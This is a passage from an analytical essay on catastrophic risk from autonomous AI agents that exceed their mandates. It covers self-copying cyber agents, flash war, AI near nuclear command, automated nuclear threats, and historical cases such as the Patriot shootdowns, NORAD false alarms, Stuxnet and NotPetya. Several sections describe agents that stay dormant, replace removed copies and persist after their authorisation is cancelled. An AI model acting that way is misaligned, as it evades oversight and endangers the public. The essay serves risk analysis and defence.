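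The governments' reactions are more relevant to the third step of Dubber and Lazar's argument. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Both were talking about AI in general, but their remarks suggest that neither would let a rival field a new weapon first.

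In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) still argues for slowing down. He also writes that the size of the risk depends on people's choices, and that well-directed AI will be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly. Better defences would remove an agent's copies sooner, which could cause a spreading agent to die out.

### Disruption that ends and harm that persists

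How long the damage lasts matters at least as much as how far the agent spreads. The world produces about $300 billion of goods and services a day. Stopping a tenth of that would be extraordinarily hard. An attack that did so would cost $30 billion a day, or $630 billion after three weeks, and would have to last about eleven months to cost $10 trillion. Some of the lost business would return afterwards, as factories worked overtime and customers made delayed purchases.

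Most breakdowns end much sooner. In August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and most had power again within about two days. Engineers could restart the grid quickly because little of the equipment was broken and nobody was attacking it. A company can also rebuild wiped computers from backups within days or weeks if the attacker can't reach the backups. High-voltage transformers can take a year or more to replace, so an agent that destroyed many at once would do far more lasting harm than one that only switched them off.

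A self-copying agent could also attack again during the repairs. This is the most serious part of Dubber and Lazar's argument, because it would turn a short disruption into a series of them. They imagine copies that stay dormant for long periods and replace any that defenders remove, and they fear that removing them all could require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that change through use, makes a related point about instructions and memories that pass from one agent to another. Correcting the source does not correct the copies, which may remain active after the original authorisation has ended. A government could therefore cancel an agent's mandate without the cancellation reaching every copy.

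Still, copies that survive do not necessarily keep causing harm, because they do no damage while dormant and give defenders a chance to find them when active. Engineers can also disconnect a power station from outside networks and run it by hand while they clean its computers, if it still has manual controls and people who know how to use them. Dubber and Lazar recommend keeping such controls, dividing networks into separate sections and storing essential records on paper, but they note that many operators have not done so because of the cost. Jackson (2026) similarly argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of a country's AI strategy. These measures would also help against ordinary hackers, so they would be useful even if self-copying agents never appeared.

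Causing ten million deaths would be harder than causing $10 trillion in damage. If several months without reliable power and water killed one person in a hundred, the failure would have to affect a billion people. An agent would have to keep essential services down across several large countries while their engineers and armies tried to restore them, and outside relief would also have to fail. A long blackout in one poor or besieged country could kill hundreds of thousands. Dubber and Lazar make a plausible case for that outcome if states build the agents they describe, but they do not explain how the toll would reach ten million.

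Governments could add to the harm by trying to stop it. Disconnecting large parts of the internet might slow the copies, but it would also cut off hospitals, payments and the engineers doing the repairs. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran four exercises in which participants playing senior American officials recommended a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The attack was a premise of the exercises, so they are not evidence that one is likely. Real officials would first have to work out whether an agent had exceeded its mandate or the state that built it had attacked deliberately. If they guessed wrong, they might order a military response to an accident.

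## The argument that a small error near nuclear forces could start a nuclear war

A tiny error by a machine could start a nuclear war if a government with nuclear weapons mistook it for an attack and launched its missiles. This route to catastrophe does not require millions of drones or thousands of copies of a cyber agent, because the missiles and the crews trained to fire them already exist.

Under the definition that Maas and colleagues adopt, unintentional escalation happens when one side takes a step that it considers harmless but the other considers serious. An agent that exceeds its mandate makes this worse, because the step may surprise both sides. If its government knows what happened, it can explain this to its rival, although the rival may not believe it. If the government doesn't know, it will deny responsibility and appear to be lying. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026)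 gives simulated leaders a milder version of this problem, in which the side that escalated by accident knows that it did.

### Six ways AI could raise the risk

Nuclear command, control and communications ("nuclear command" for short) covers the warning, communication and weapon systems that a state needs to order a nuclear strike and prevent an unauthorised one, and the people who run those systems. Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI used in, around or against nuclear command could make nuclear war more likely.

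An error could most directly start a nuclear war if software could authorise a launch, or choose the targets once a leader had ordered one. The Soviet Union came close to this with a Cold War system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, described in Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025). Once someone switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether its link to the leadership still worked. If the link had failed, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. That official was the last safeguard, and would probably have known little beyond what the system reported.

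Few governments seem to want to automate nuclear launch further than the Soviet Union did. Maas and colleagues note that senior American defence officials have ruled out automated launch and that Chinese military AI programmes do not appear to focus on it, although two American commentators called in 2019 for an AI-based Dead Hand. Such a system would also be hard to train, because engineers have few reliable pictures of targets such as mobile missile launchers and no data on what a war between two nuclear-armed states using their nuclear weapons looks like.

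AI could also put leaders under more pressure by speeding up a conflict. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, fears that they may feel compelled to authorise a response before they fully understand the situation. If generals believe that a rival's software can plan a strike in minutes, they may rush their own decisions even if no such software exists.

Software outside nuclear command can also affect it. Maas and colleagues mention electricity grids, the computers that hold intelligence, and the vehicles and vessels that carry or guard warheads. Suppose an agent managing a region's power supply cuts power to some users during a heatwave, including a warning radar. If this happened during a crisis, the radar's crew would see their screens go dark, as they would expect at the start of an attack.

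AI could also corrupt the information leaders rely on. Fabricated recordings or reports might persuade a government that its rival was mobilising. A third country or a terrorist group could spread them to set two enemies against each other, which Maas and colleagues call "catalytic" escalation.

AI tools might also attack nuclear command directly. In war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, which Schwartz and Horowitz summarise, some groups of military officers, officials and academics were given a tool for hacking their opponent's nuclear command, and many used it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with the tool launched a nuclear attack. People take risks in a game that they would not take in a real crisis, so the real percentages would probably be lower. But the players' willingness to hack nuclear command is still troubling, because a real victim would have to guess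 what the intruder meant to do next.

Finally, AI could make each side less confident that it could retaliate after a surprise attack. Submarines deter such attacks because they are hard to find. If cheap naval drones could follow them, a country might feel obliged to fire its submarines' missiles early in a crisis, before it lost the submarines. Drones that loitered near missile bases could have the same effect, even if they only took photographs. Competition for these advantages may also tempt governments to deploy AI before it is safe.

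Several of these six dangers can arise while every agent stays within its mandate. The drone that follows a submarine is doing what its navy ordered, and a leader can panic over a rival's software that works perfectly. The question of exceeding a mandate arises when an agent launches or recommends a launch in error, interferes with nuclear command by mistake, or enters an area or network its operators had put off limits. The other dangers are still relevant because they determine how a nervous government will interpret such a mistake.

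### Flash war

A misstep is easier to contain if people have time to discuss it. Scharre uses the term "flash war" for a conflict in which automated forces react to one another faster than leaders can intervene. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but Scharre noted in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that protect stock exchanges.

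Two navies might be patrolling a disputed strait with armed drones when one drone mistakes a burst of radio interference for jamming. Following its rules for self-defence, it fires at the source, a rival drone. The rival's other drones have instructions to return fire, and they sink a small patrol boat with a crew of twelve. A coastal battery then fires automatically at the missile's launch point. Each machine after the first has followed its rules, and the whole exchange has taken ninety seconds. By the time the two defence ministers reach their telephones, each has a list of losses and a recording that seems to show the other side escalating.

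Scharre said in an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours that armies might accept this danger to keep up with their competitors. If a competitor's machines make worse decisions but make them faster, an army that waits for human judgement may lose before it has acted. Both sides therefore have a reason to remove the pauses in which somebody could have noticed the mistake.

A nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and a government that can retaliate after being hit gains little from deciding in seconds. Flash wars are more plausible where the pace depends on decisions rather than weapons, as in cyberspace or between drones at close range. This is good reason to doubt that machines could fight an entire nuclear war at machine speed, but less reason to doubt that a rapid exchange between machines could start a war that then continues slowly. In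 the strait, for example, the coastal battery might have destroyed a radar that also watched for nuclear missiles. The leaders would then have plenty of time, but they would spend it deciding how to respond to a real attack on their warning system.

### An intruder in a shared network

A cyber agent could create the same confusion without firing anything. Suppose a government authorises an agent to map a rival's air-defence network during a crisis. The agent finds a trusted connection to another server and follows it to help complete the map. That server also carries orders to nuclear missile units. The agent copies some files but changes nothing.

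The rival's engineers discover an intruder in a computer they would need to retaliate. They cannot tell whether it is there to read messages or to block them, since both begin with the same break-in. Their commanders might move mobile missiles out of their bases to protect them. The first government would see this by satellite and, not knowing what its agent had done, might conclude that the rival was preparing to strike.

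How likely this is depends on how a country arranges its forces. According to Maas and colleagues, China has land- and sea-based weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so an attack on its conventional forces could easily affect its nuclear ones. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and the systems that command them do not support conventional operations. An agent that strayed from a British air-defence network would therefore be much less likely to reach the nuclear command systems. Separating nuclear and conventional networks would protect any country from this kind of mistake, although it costs money and an attacker may not know where the boundary lies.

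### Multiplying the chances

Both stories have the same structure. An error has to occur, the other side has to take it for a deliberate act and retaliate with force, and the fighting has to become nuclear:

*nuclear wars expected per decade = errors per decade × chance of being read as deliberate × chance of armed retaliation × chance of nuclear use*

Nobody knows how often such errors would happen or how likely they would be to escalate, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose that autonomous agents make ten serious errors per decade near the forces of nuclear-armed states. The other side reads one in ten of these errors as deliberate and retaliates with force in one in ten of those cases. The fighting then becomes nuclear in one in twenty of the cases where it retaliates. The result is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 nuclear wars per decade, or about one every 2,000 years.

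Doubling the three chances while keeping the number of errors the same gives 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.04, which is eight times as high. Over a century, the chance of at least one nuclear war rises from about 5% to about 33%. Few people could say with confidence whether a government would misread 10% or 20% of such errors, but the answer determines whether the danger is remote or among the worst that humanity faces.

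Reductions in the three chances also multiply. Halving each one would cut the original figure to an eighth, or 0.000625. A reliable hotline, a habit of waiting for a second source and a rule against arming patrol drones might each lower the risk only modestly, but together they would lower it a great deal.

Averages can hide most of the danger, because the three chances tend to rise together in a crisis. Suppose nine of the ten errors happen in calm times, when the chances are 5%, 5% and 1%, and the tenth happens in a crisis, when they are 50%, 40% and 20%. The average of each chance over all ten errors is lower than in the first example. But the tenth error alone contributes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the other nine together contribute about 0.0002. Governments can see nuclear use as likely in some circumstances. American intelligence agencies once put the chance that Russia would use a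 nuclear weapon as high as 50% if its lines in southern Ukraine collapsed, according to press reports that Schwartz and Horowitz cite. An agent's peacetime actions therefore matter much less than whether its operators restrain it when a crisis begins.

The world has avoided nuclear war since 1945 despite many errors, including the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, but this is only limited reassurance. If the risk had been 0.04 per decade throughout, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for eight decades would still have been about 72%. At 0.005 per decade, it would have been about 96%. The record is consistent with both figures, and it comes from a period in which people made nearly all the important decisions.

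AI may also reduce some of the numbers in the chain. Schwartz and Horowitz describe optimists who expect it to make warning systems more accurate, with fewer false alarms and more time for leaders. Maas and colleagues are more cautious about adding automatic safeguards, because each one makes the whole system more complicated and harder to understand, and can encourage its operators to stop checking. In a survey of 85 experts by Onderco and Zutt, cited by Schwartz and Horowitz, a large majority thought that emerging technologies such as AI increased the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation. That is informed opinion, but nobody has measured whether AI raises or lowers the risk in a real warning system.

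### What the promises of human control cover

Governments reply that people will remain in charge. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said so in some form: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

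If states keep these promises, no computer will launch a nuclear missile by itself, which would deal with the most direct of the six dangers. But in the strait and shared network scenarios, a person makes the final decision based on a misunderstanding, and the promises do nothing to prevent that misunderstanding.

The promises differ in how much of the decision process they cover. In November 2024, China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This still allows AI to produce the warnings, assessments and lists of options that reach the person who decides. France and Britain go further and promise human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". An AI system that summarises radar data could fall under the French and British formula but not the Chinese and American one.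 Neither formula specifies how much involvement is enough, so a tired officer who approves whatever appears on the screen is arguably involved.

A computer program that only advises people can still help cause a nuclear scare. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials mostly fed it data that confirmed their fears of American aggression, and its biased assessments contributed to the scare of 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. VRYAN could not launch weapons, and people were in control throughout, but its calculations reflected their own suspicions. People also tend to trust computers too readily, which psychologists call automation bias, so a modern system with a better reputation might be harder to doubt.

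A state can keep a promise about nuclear weapons and still send an armed drone to patrol beside a rival's missile base, because the promise doesn't restrict conventional weapons. Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether a state was keeping its promise, because the relevant software is among a government's most closely guarded secrets.

Most countries want something broader. The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (1 December 2025) demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command, including any part that uses AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice, and to confirm that systems that use AI will not initiate decisions on nuclear use autonomously. Beyond the risk of AI launching weapons itself, the resolution warns that AI could shorten the time for a response and distort the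 information people act on.

The Assembly adopted the resolution, which demands human control, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and six nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Four of these governments promise human control themselves. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that all the nuclear weapons states either voted against the resolution or abstained.

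This does not mean that they secretly plan to automate their missiles, since a government can accept a principle and still refuse to let other countries define it or ask for reports on it. When the United States opposed a companion resolution on military AI, its delegation objected to a path towards "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and the nuclear one lacks the support of the states whose behaviour it is meant to change. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes it as a cautious step still limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The Assembly put the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, which opened in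 September 2026.

### Why a government might automate a nuclear threat

Promises are more likely to last if nobody gains by breaking them. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether a government might gain from having a machine carry out its nuclear threats. Their idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who compared nuclear crises to a game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. A leader who threatens nuclear war may seem to be bluffing, since carrying out the threat would be suicidal. A computer that launches automatically could make the threat more believable because the leader would not have to decide to go through with it.

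The researchers asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read a version in which Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft but did not mention nuclear weapons. They then read one or both of two versions with an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one, Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

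In September 2023, 800 members of the public took part in the experiment. Those who read the automated threat rated a Russian nuclear attack 12.3 percentage points more likely if NATO defied the warning than those who read the threat under Putin's control. In the automated group, 20% strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9% in the other group. The automated group also rated an accidental launch over 13 points more likely. The wording may explain part of these differences, because it stated bluntly that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. In February 2024, the researchers removed that sentence and repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people. The automated threat was still more believable, but the difference in willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

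The third experiment, in October 2024, used the milder wording on 117 members of the British Parliament. They put the chance of a Russian attack at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated, and their estimates of the risk of an accident did not differ significantly. But their support for defying Russia was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when facing a machine that nobody could bargain with, or may have expected voters to forgive them more easily for giving in to one.

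The experiments found some evidence of an advantage, but it was uneven, and the most relevant group showed it on only one of two measures. Respondents answered a questionnaire about an invented war and knew that the automatic system existed and was switched on, whereas a real opponent might suspect a bluff. The experiments also tested people receiving a threat, so they cannot show whether any leader would dare to make one. They do suggest that leaders would be most tempted to do so in a severe crisis, when an error is also most likely to end in war.

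An automated threat would also remove the step where a person might recognise an accident. Suppose a NATO drone on a reconnaissance flight lost its way and crossed into the forbidden area, and Russian radar correctly identified it as a strike aircraft. The Russian system would launch as its government had ordered, so only the drone would have exceeded its mandate. Nobody in Moscow would have had the chance to consider that a lone aircraft might have crossed by accident.

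### How many people a nuclear war would kill

The chain ends with the first use of a nuclear weapon, which is not yet a global catastrophe. The American atomic bombs killed at least 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 74,000 in Nagasaki. A single weapon fired at a fleet or an empty desert might kill far fewer, and leaders might stop there. The risk of ten million deaths is therefore the result of the chain multiplied by the chance that the war would escalate to that scale. If that chance were one in two, the figure of 0.005 per decade would fall to 0.0025.

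A large nuclear exchange would exceed the threshold many times over. Maas and colleagues cite a 1962 American war plan that would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on such plans, later recalled projections of up to 600 million deaths worldwide, partly from fallout drifting over neutral and friendly countries. Arsenals have shrunk since then, but these estimates left out the effects on the climate.

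In the early 1980s, Carl Sagan and other scientists argued that cities burning in a nuclear war would send soot into the stratosphere, above the weather. Rain cannot wash it out there, so it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, an effect called nuclear winter. In *Nature Food*, Xia and colleagues (2022) simulated the climate after different quantities of soot and used the results to estimate crops, livestock and fish catches. In their smallest case, a war between India and Pakistan with 100 relatively small weapons produces 5 million tonnes of soot, and about 250 million people are without food two years later. With larger weapons, such a war could starve more than 2 billion people. A war between the United States and Russia, with 150 million tonnes of soot, could starve more than 5 billion.

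These totals are for a world in which countries stop trading food, and they depend most on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fire itself for a regional war and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it within weeks, in which case the cooling would be slight. Alan Robock, a climate scientist who also worked on the famine study, replied with his colleagues that the simulated area contained too little fuel and that the simulation had stopped too early. Both groups could be right about different targets, because a dense city centre holds much more fuel than a suburb and a hotter fire lifts its smoke higher.

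*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review by the US National Academies, found large uncertainties at every stage, from the number of weapons and the amount of material that would burn to the response of farms and markets, and called for more research. The review supports neither treating 5 billion deaths as an established figure nor dismissing the danger of famine.

The dispute matters less for whether a war would reach the threshold of ten million deaths than for how far it would exceed it. Xia and colleagues estimate that the explosions and fires in the smallest war they modeled would kill about 27 million people, not counting deaths from famine. It is much more doubtful that a nuclear war could end humanity. Maas and colleagues mention analyses in which humanity survives even if more than 90% of people die, and researchers at RAND have reached a similar view. Critics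 reply that the survivors might never rebuild or might slowly die out.

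## Past accidents with automated weapons, warning systems and state malware

Armed forces have used automated weapons and warning systems for decades, and official inquiries have examined several of their failures. States have also released malware that spread by itself. These cases give some evidence of how far an error goes before somebody stops it, but nobody can measure the chance that a government would mistake a machine's error for an attack.

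### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks and classifies objects in the sky and fires missiles to intercept them. In its automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an army psychologist. One of its engineers told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many other objects it could hit.

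During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries had authority to intercept ballistic missiles and to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. They had no role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. They still shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The battery sent an electronic query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

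The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the many contributory factors the British inquiry found. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq might have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's reply system had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft could answer. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew saw little of the wider air picture. If the battery's crew had waited to fire, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

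American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The shootdown involved a mistaken target rather than a weapon malfunction, since the only broken part the British inquiry identified was in the aircraft.

Commanders responded by keeping the launchers on standby. The computers could still track targets automatically, but they could not fire until somebody switched a launcher back to ready, which was supposed to give people time to recheck the target. On 2 April, by Hawley's account, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. There was no ballistic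 missile to intercept, and the missile it fired hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, and that the centre ordered the launch of two interceptors. In this account, people decided to fire, and the second battery made the mistake worse because it was wrong in the same way as the first, so the batteries and the centre became more confident as they shared reports. In Hawley's account, by contrast, nobody decided to fire, and a precaution introduced after the first accident helped to cause the second.

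The shootdowns ended when the Air Force, which controlled the batteries' operations, forbade them to fire without its approval, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during the campaign, but the rule also gave up most of the batteries' ability to defend against missiles. Hawley considers the outcome partly luck, because Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles and approval would often have come too late to stop one.

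The batteries had enough missiles to kill far more than three people. The error rate was also very low. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot units, so the batteries may have had millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. If there were four million, two shootdowns would mean one error in two million. But only nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas the Patriots protected, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every real target. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* points out that automation would have made more sense against a heavy missile attack.

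The board also describes a similar mistake that people made without such automation in the same war, when the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery because they thought it was the enemy's.

The army had good reason to expect trouble. The friend-or-foe system had performed badly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The army acknowledged in a briefing that Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of their skill at following other air traffic, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). In a 1992 paper, Hawley had warned about relying on the automatic mode. The army later taught crews to question the computer, but he reports that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

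### False alarms at NORAD

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) watches for missile attacks on the United States and Canada. In 1979, it used computers to combine satellite and radar data and send warnings to other command posts, but the computers could not launch anything.

On 9 November 1979, US warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Leaders decided against retaliation six minutes later, when satellite data did not confirm any missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, and nobody died.

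According to the National Security Archive, the data came from software that simulated a Soviet attack and was being tested at the time. The Archive calls the usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), concluded that the failure was preventable. The GAO's 1981 report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* describes how NORAD then built a separate site for developing and testing software.

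The Soviet leadership complained to Washington about the "extreme danger" of such alarms. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would keep them under control, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment began replacing zeros with twos in the part of a routine message that gave the number of attacking missiles. The bomber command's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines, then more. Its duty officer telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The officer still sent the bomber crews to start their engines. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes, because the sensors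 showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

Stopping the military response took longer. A duty officer at the Pentagon called a higher-level conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Under the procedures for such a conference, the airborne command post in the Pacific prepared for take-off, and it took off after NORAD's commander confirmed there was no threat. Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false attack appeared again, and the bomber crews restarted their engines.

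The two senators, who investigated at the request of the Armed Services Committee's chairman, concluded that the country had been nowhere near nuclear war. They judged that "the total system worked properly" because people had corrected the machine's errors. GAO wrote that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both judgements can be true, since a crisis can begin without either side being about to launch, but they would lead a government to different priorities.

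Not every false alarm would contain the clues that reassured the officers in 1980. The random twos showed an absurd attack, which was easy to disbelieve. The 1979 software was designed to simulate a realistic attack, so the officers could rely much less on the pattern and had to check it against the sensors. Hart and Goldwater also worried that stray data could appear just before a real attack and leave officers at the command posts arguing about a fault.

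False indications were routine. In the eighteen months to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms went on to the next level, which involved more senior commanders. None reached the final level, which would have brought in the president. False events continued despite later repairs, according to GAO's 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

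### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

The best-known Soviet false alarm came when tensions were much higher. On 1 September 1983, Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace, killing 269 people. Scharre's *Army of None* says the Soviet Union was already on alert for retaliation when, just after midnight on 26 September, a new satellite system called Oko reported an American missile launch.

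Oko was designed to detect launches and pass the warning up the chain of command. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the satellite control bunker near Moscow. The system reported one missile and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real before ground radars could have detected any missiles over the horizon.

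He reported a false alarm. In interviews many years later, he said he had expected a real American attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, not five, and had not trusted the new system, but had been far from certain. The radars later detected no missiles. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had lined up with the satellites' view and looked like the flame of a rocket.

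If Petrov had passed on the warning as real, the result might have been a higher alert rather than a war. He is often called the man who saved the world, which assumes that his superiors would have launched. Russia's mission to the United Nations disputed this in 2006, saying that a decision to use nuclear weapons needed confirmation from several systems. The Russian government has an interest in saying so, but the American procedure also relied on independent sensors. American intelligence might have noticed a higher alert in that tense month and reacted to it.

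He doubted the warning because of what he knew about strategy and about the satellite system's history, information the system itself lacked. An officer who had seen the same system give correct warnings for twenty years might have believed this one.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malware that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Press investigations attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has acknowledged it. Its exact mandate is therefore secret, but the code gives a good idea of the intended target.

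The security company Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes how Stuxnet worked. It spread between Windows computers through USB sticks and local networks, looking for industrial controllers of particular Siemens models. It then checked whether those controllers ran motors through devices from either of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian, at the very high speeds that centrifuges need. It interfered with the machinery only if everything matched, making the motors run too fast and then almost stop while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

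Symantec counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet by September 2010, roughly 60% of them in Iran. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. There are no confirmed reports of physical damage anywhere else. Companies still had to clean their computers, but a power station that used Siemens controllers could keep running while infected.

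Officials quoted by The New York Times in 2012 blamed a programming error for Stuxnet's spread beyond Natanz. Symantec traced many infections to five organisations in Iran, which suggests that the attackers may have started outside the plant and relied on contractors to carry the program in, in which case some of the spread was intended. Either way, the program's check for its intended target protected tens of thousands of unrelated machines.

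Stuxnet's makers also programmed it to stop spreading after 24 June 2012. By then, software updates had fixed the weaknesses it used. The limits they had coded on its targets, effects and duration held, even though it may have spread beyond the intended area.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry and NotPetya, the malware behind the 2017 outbreaks, had much weaker limits. Both used EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed and that the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

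WannaCry, which encrypted files and demanded a ransom, began spreading on 12 May 2017 and reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea, which denied involvement. Nobody outside the group that wrote it knows what its operators had permission to attack, or whether they meant to release it so widely. It earned little in ransoms, which makes it less likely that the attack was a carefully planned robbery.

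Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, slowed WannaCry the same day. He noticed that the program tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered the address for about ten dollars to track the infections. He learned only afterwards that WannaCry shut itself down if the address responded. This "kill switch" prevented many new infections, but it did not repair computers that were already encrypted, and other people soon released versions without it.

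The National Audit Office, which checks the British government's spending, found that the attack disrupted about a third of the 236 health service trusts in England, and estimated that they cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. More than half of the affected trusts had no confirmed infection, and many had disconnected their systems as a precaution or lost access to systems run by other organisations. Ghafur and colleagues (2019) compared the infected hospitals' records during the attack with those from normal weeks and found fewer admissions but no rise in deaths. They warned that mortality is a crude measure of harm to patients. Estimates of WannaCry's worldwide cost are around $4 billion.

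NotPetya followed on 27 June. Western governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence, but Russia denied responsibility. The attackers hijacked updates to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used for their taxes. NotPetya then spread automatically inside each company's network, using EternalBlue and passwords from the memory of infected computers. It scrambled the computers' disks and displayed a ransom demand, but had no working way to restore the data.

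NotPetya could cost a multinational company computers around the world if just one office in Ukraine was infected. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall some 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in about ten days. It had lost every copy of the directory that controls access to its network except one in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office offline before the malware arrived. In Russia itself, the state oil company Rosneft reported an attack. NotPetya had no kill switch like WannaCry's, and it slowed as companies disconnected their networks and it ran out of vulnerable machines.

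Whether this spread was unintended is disputed. The American government called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate", and damage to Russian companies is hard to explain as part of a Russian plan. NotPetya also searched for nearby machines on internal networks rather than scanning the whole internet as WannaCry did, which suggests that the attackers wanted to limit its spread. But the security company ESET found that the hijacked updates collected the official registration number of each company using M.E.Doc, so the attackers could have known which foreign businesses they would hit. Craig Williams of the technology company Cisco argued that the attack was a deliberate warning to anyone doing business in Ukraine. If he is right, most of the harm abroad was within the attackers' mandate rather than an accident.

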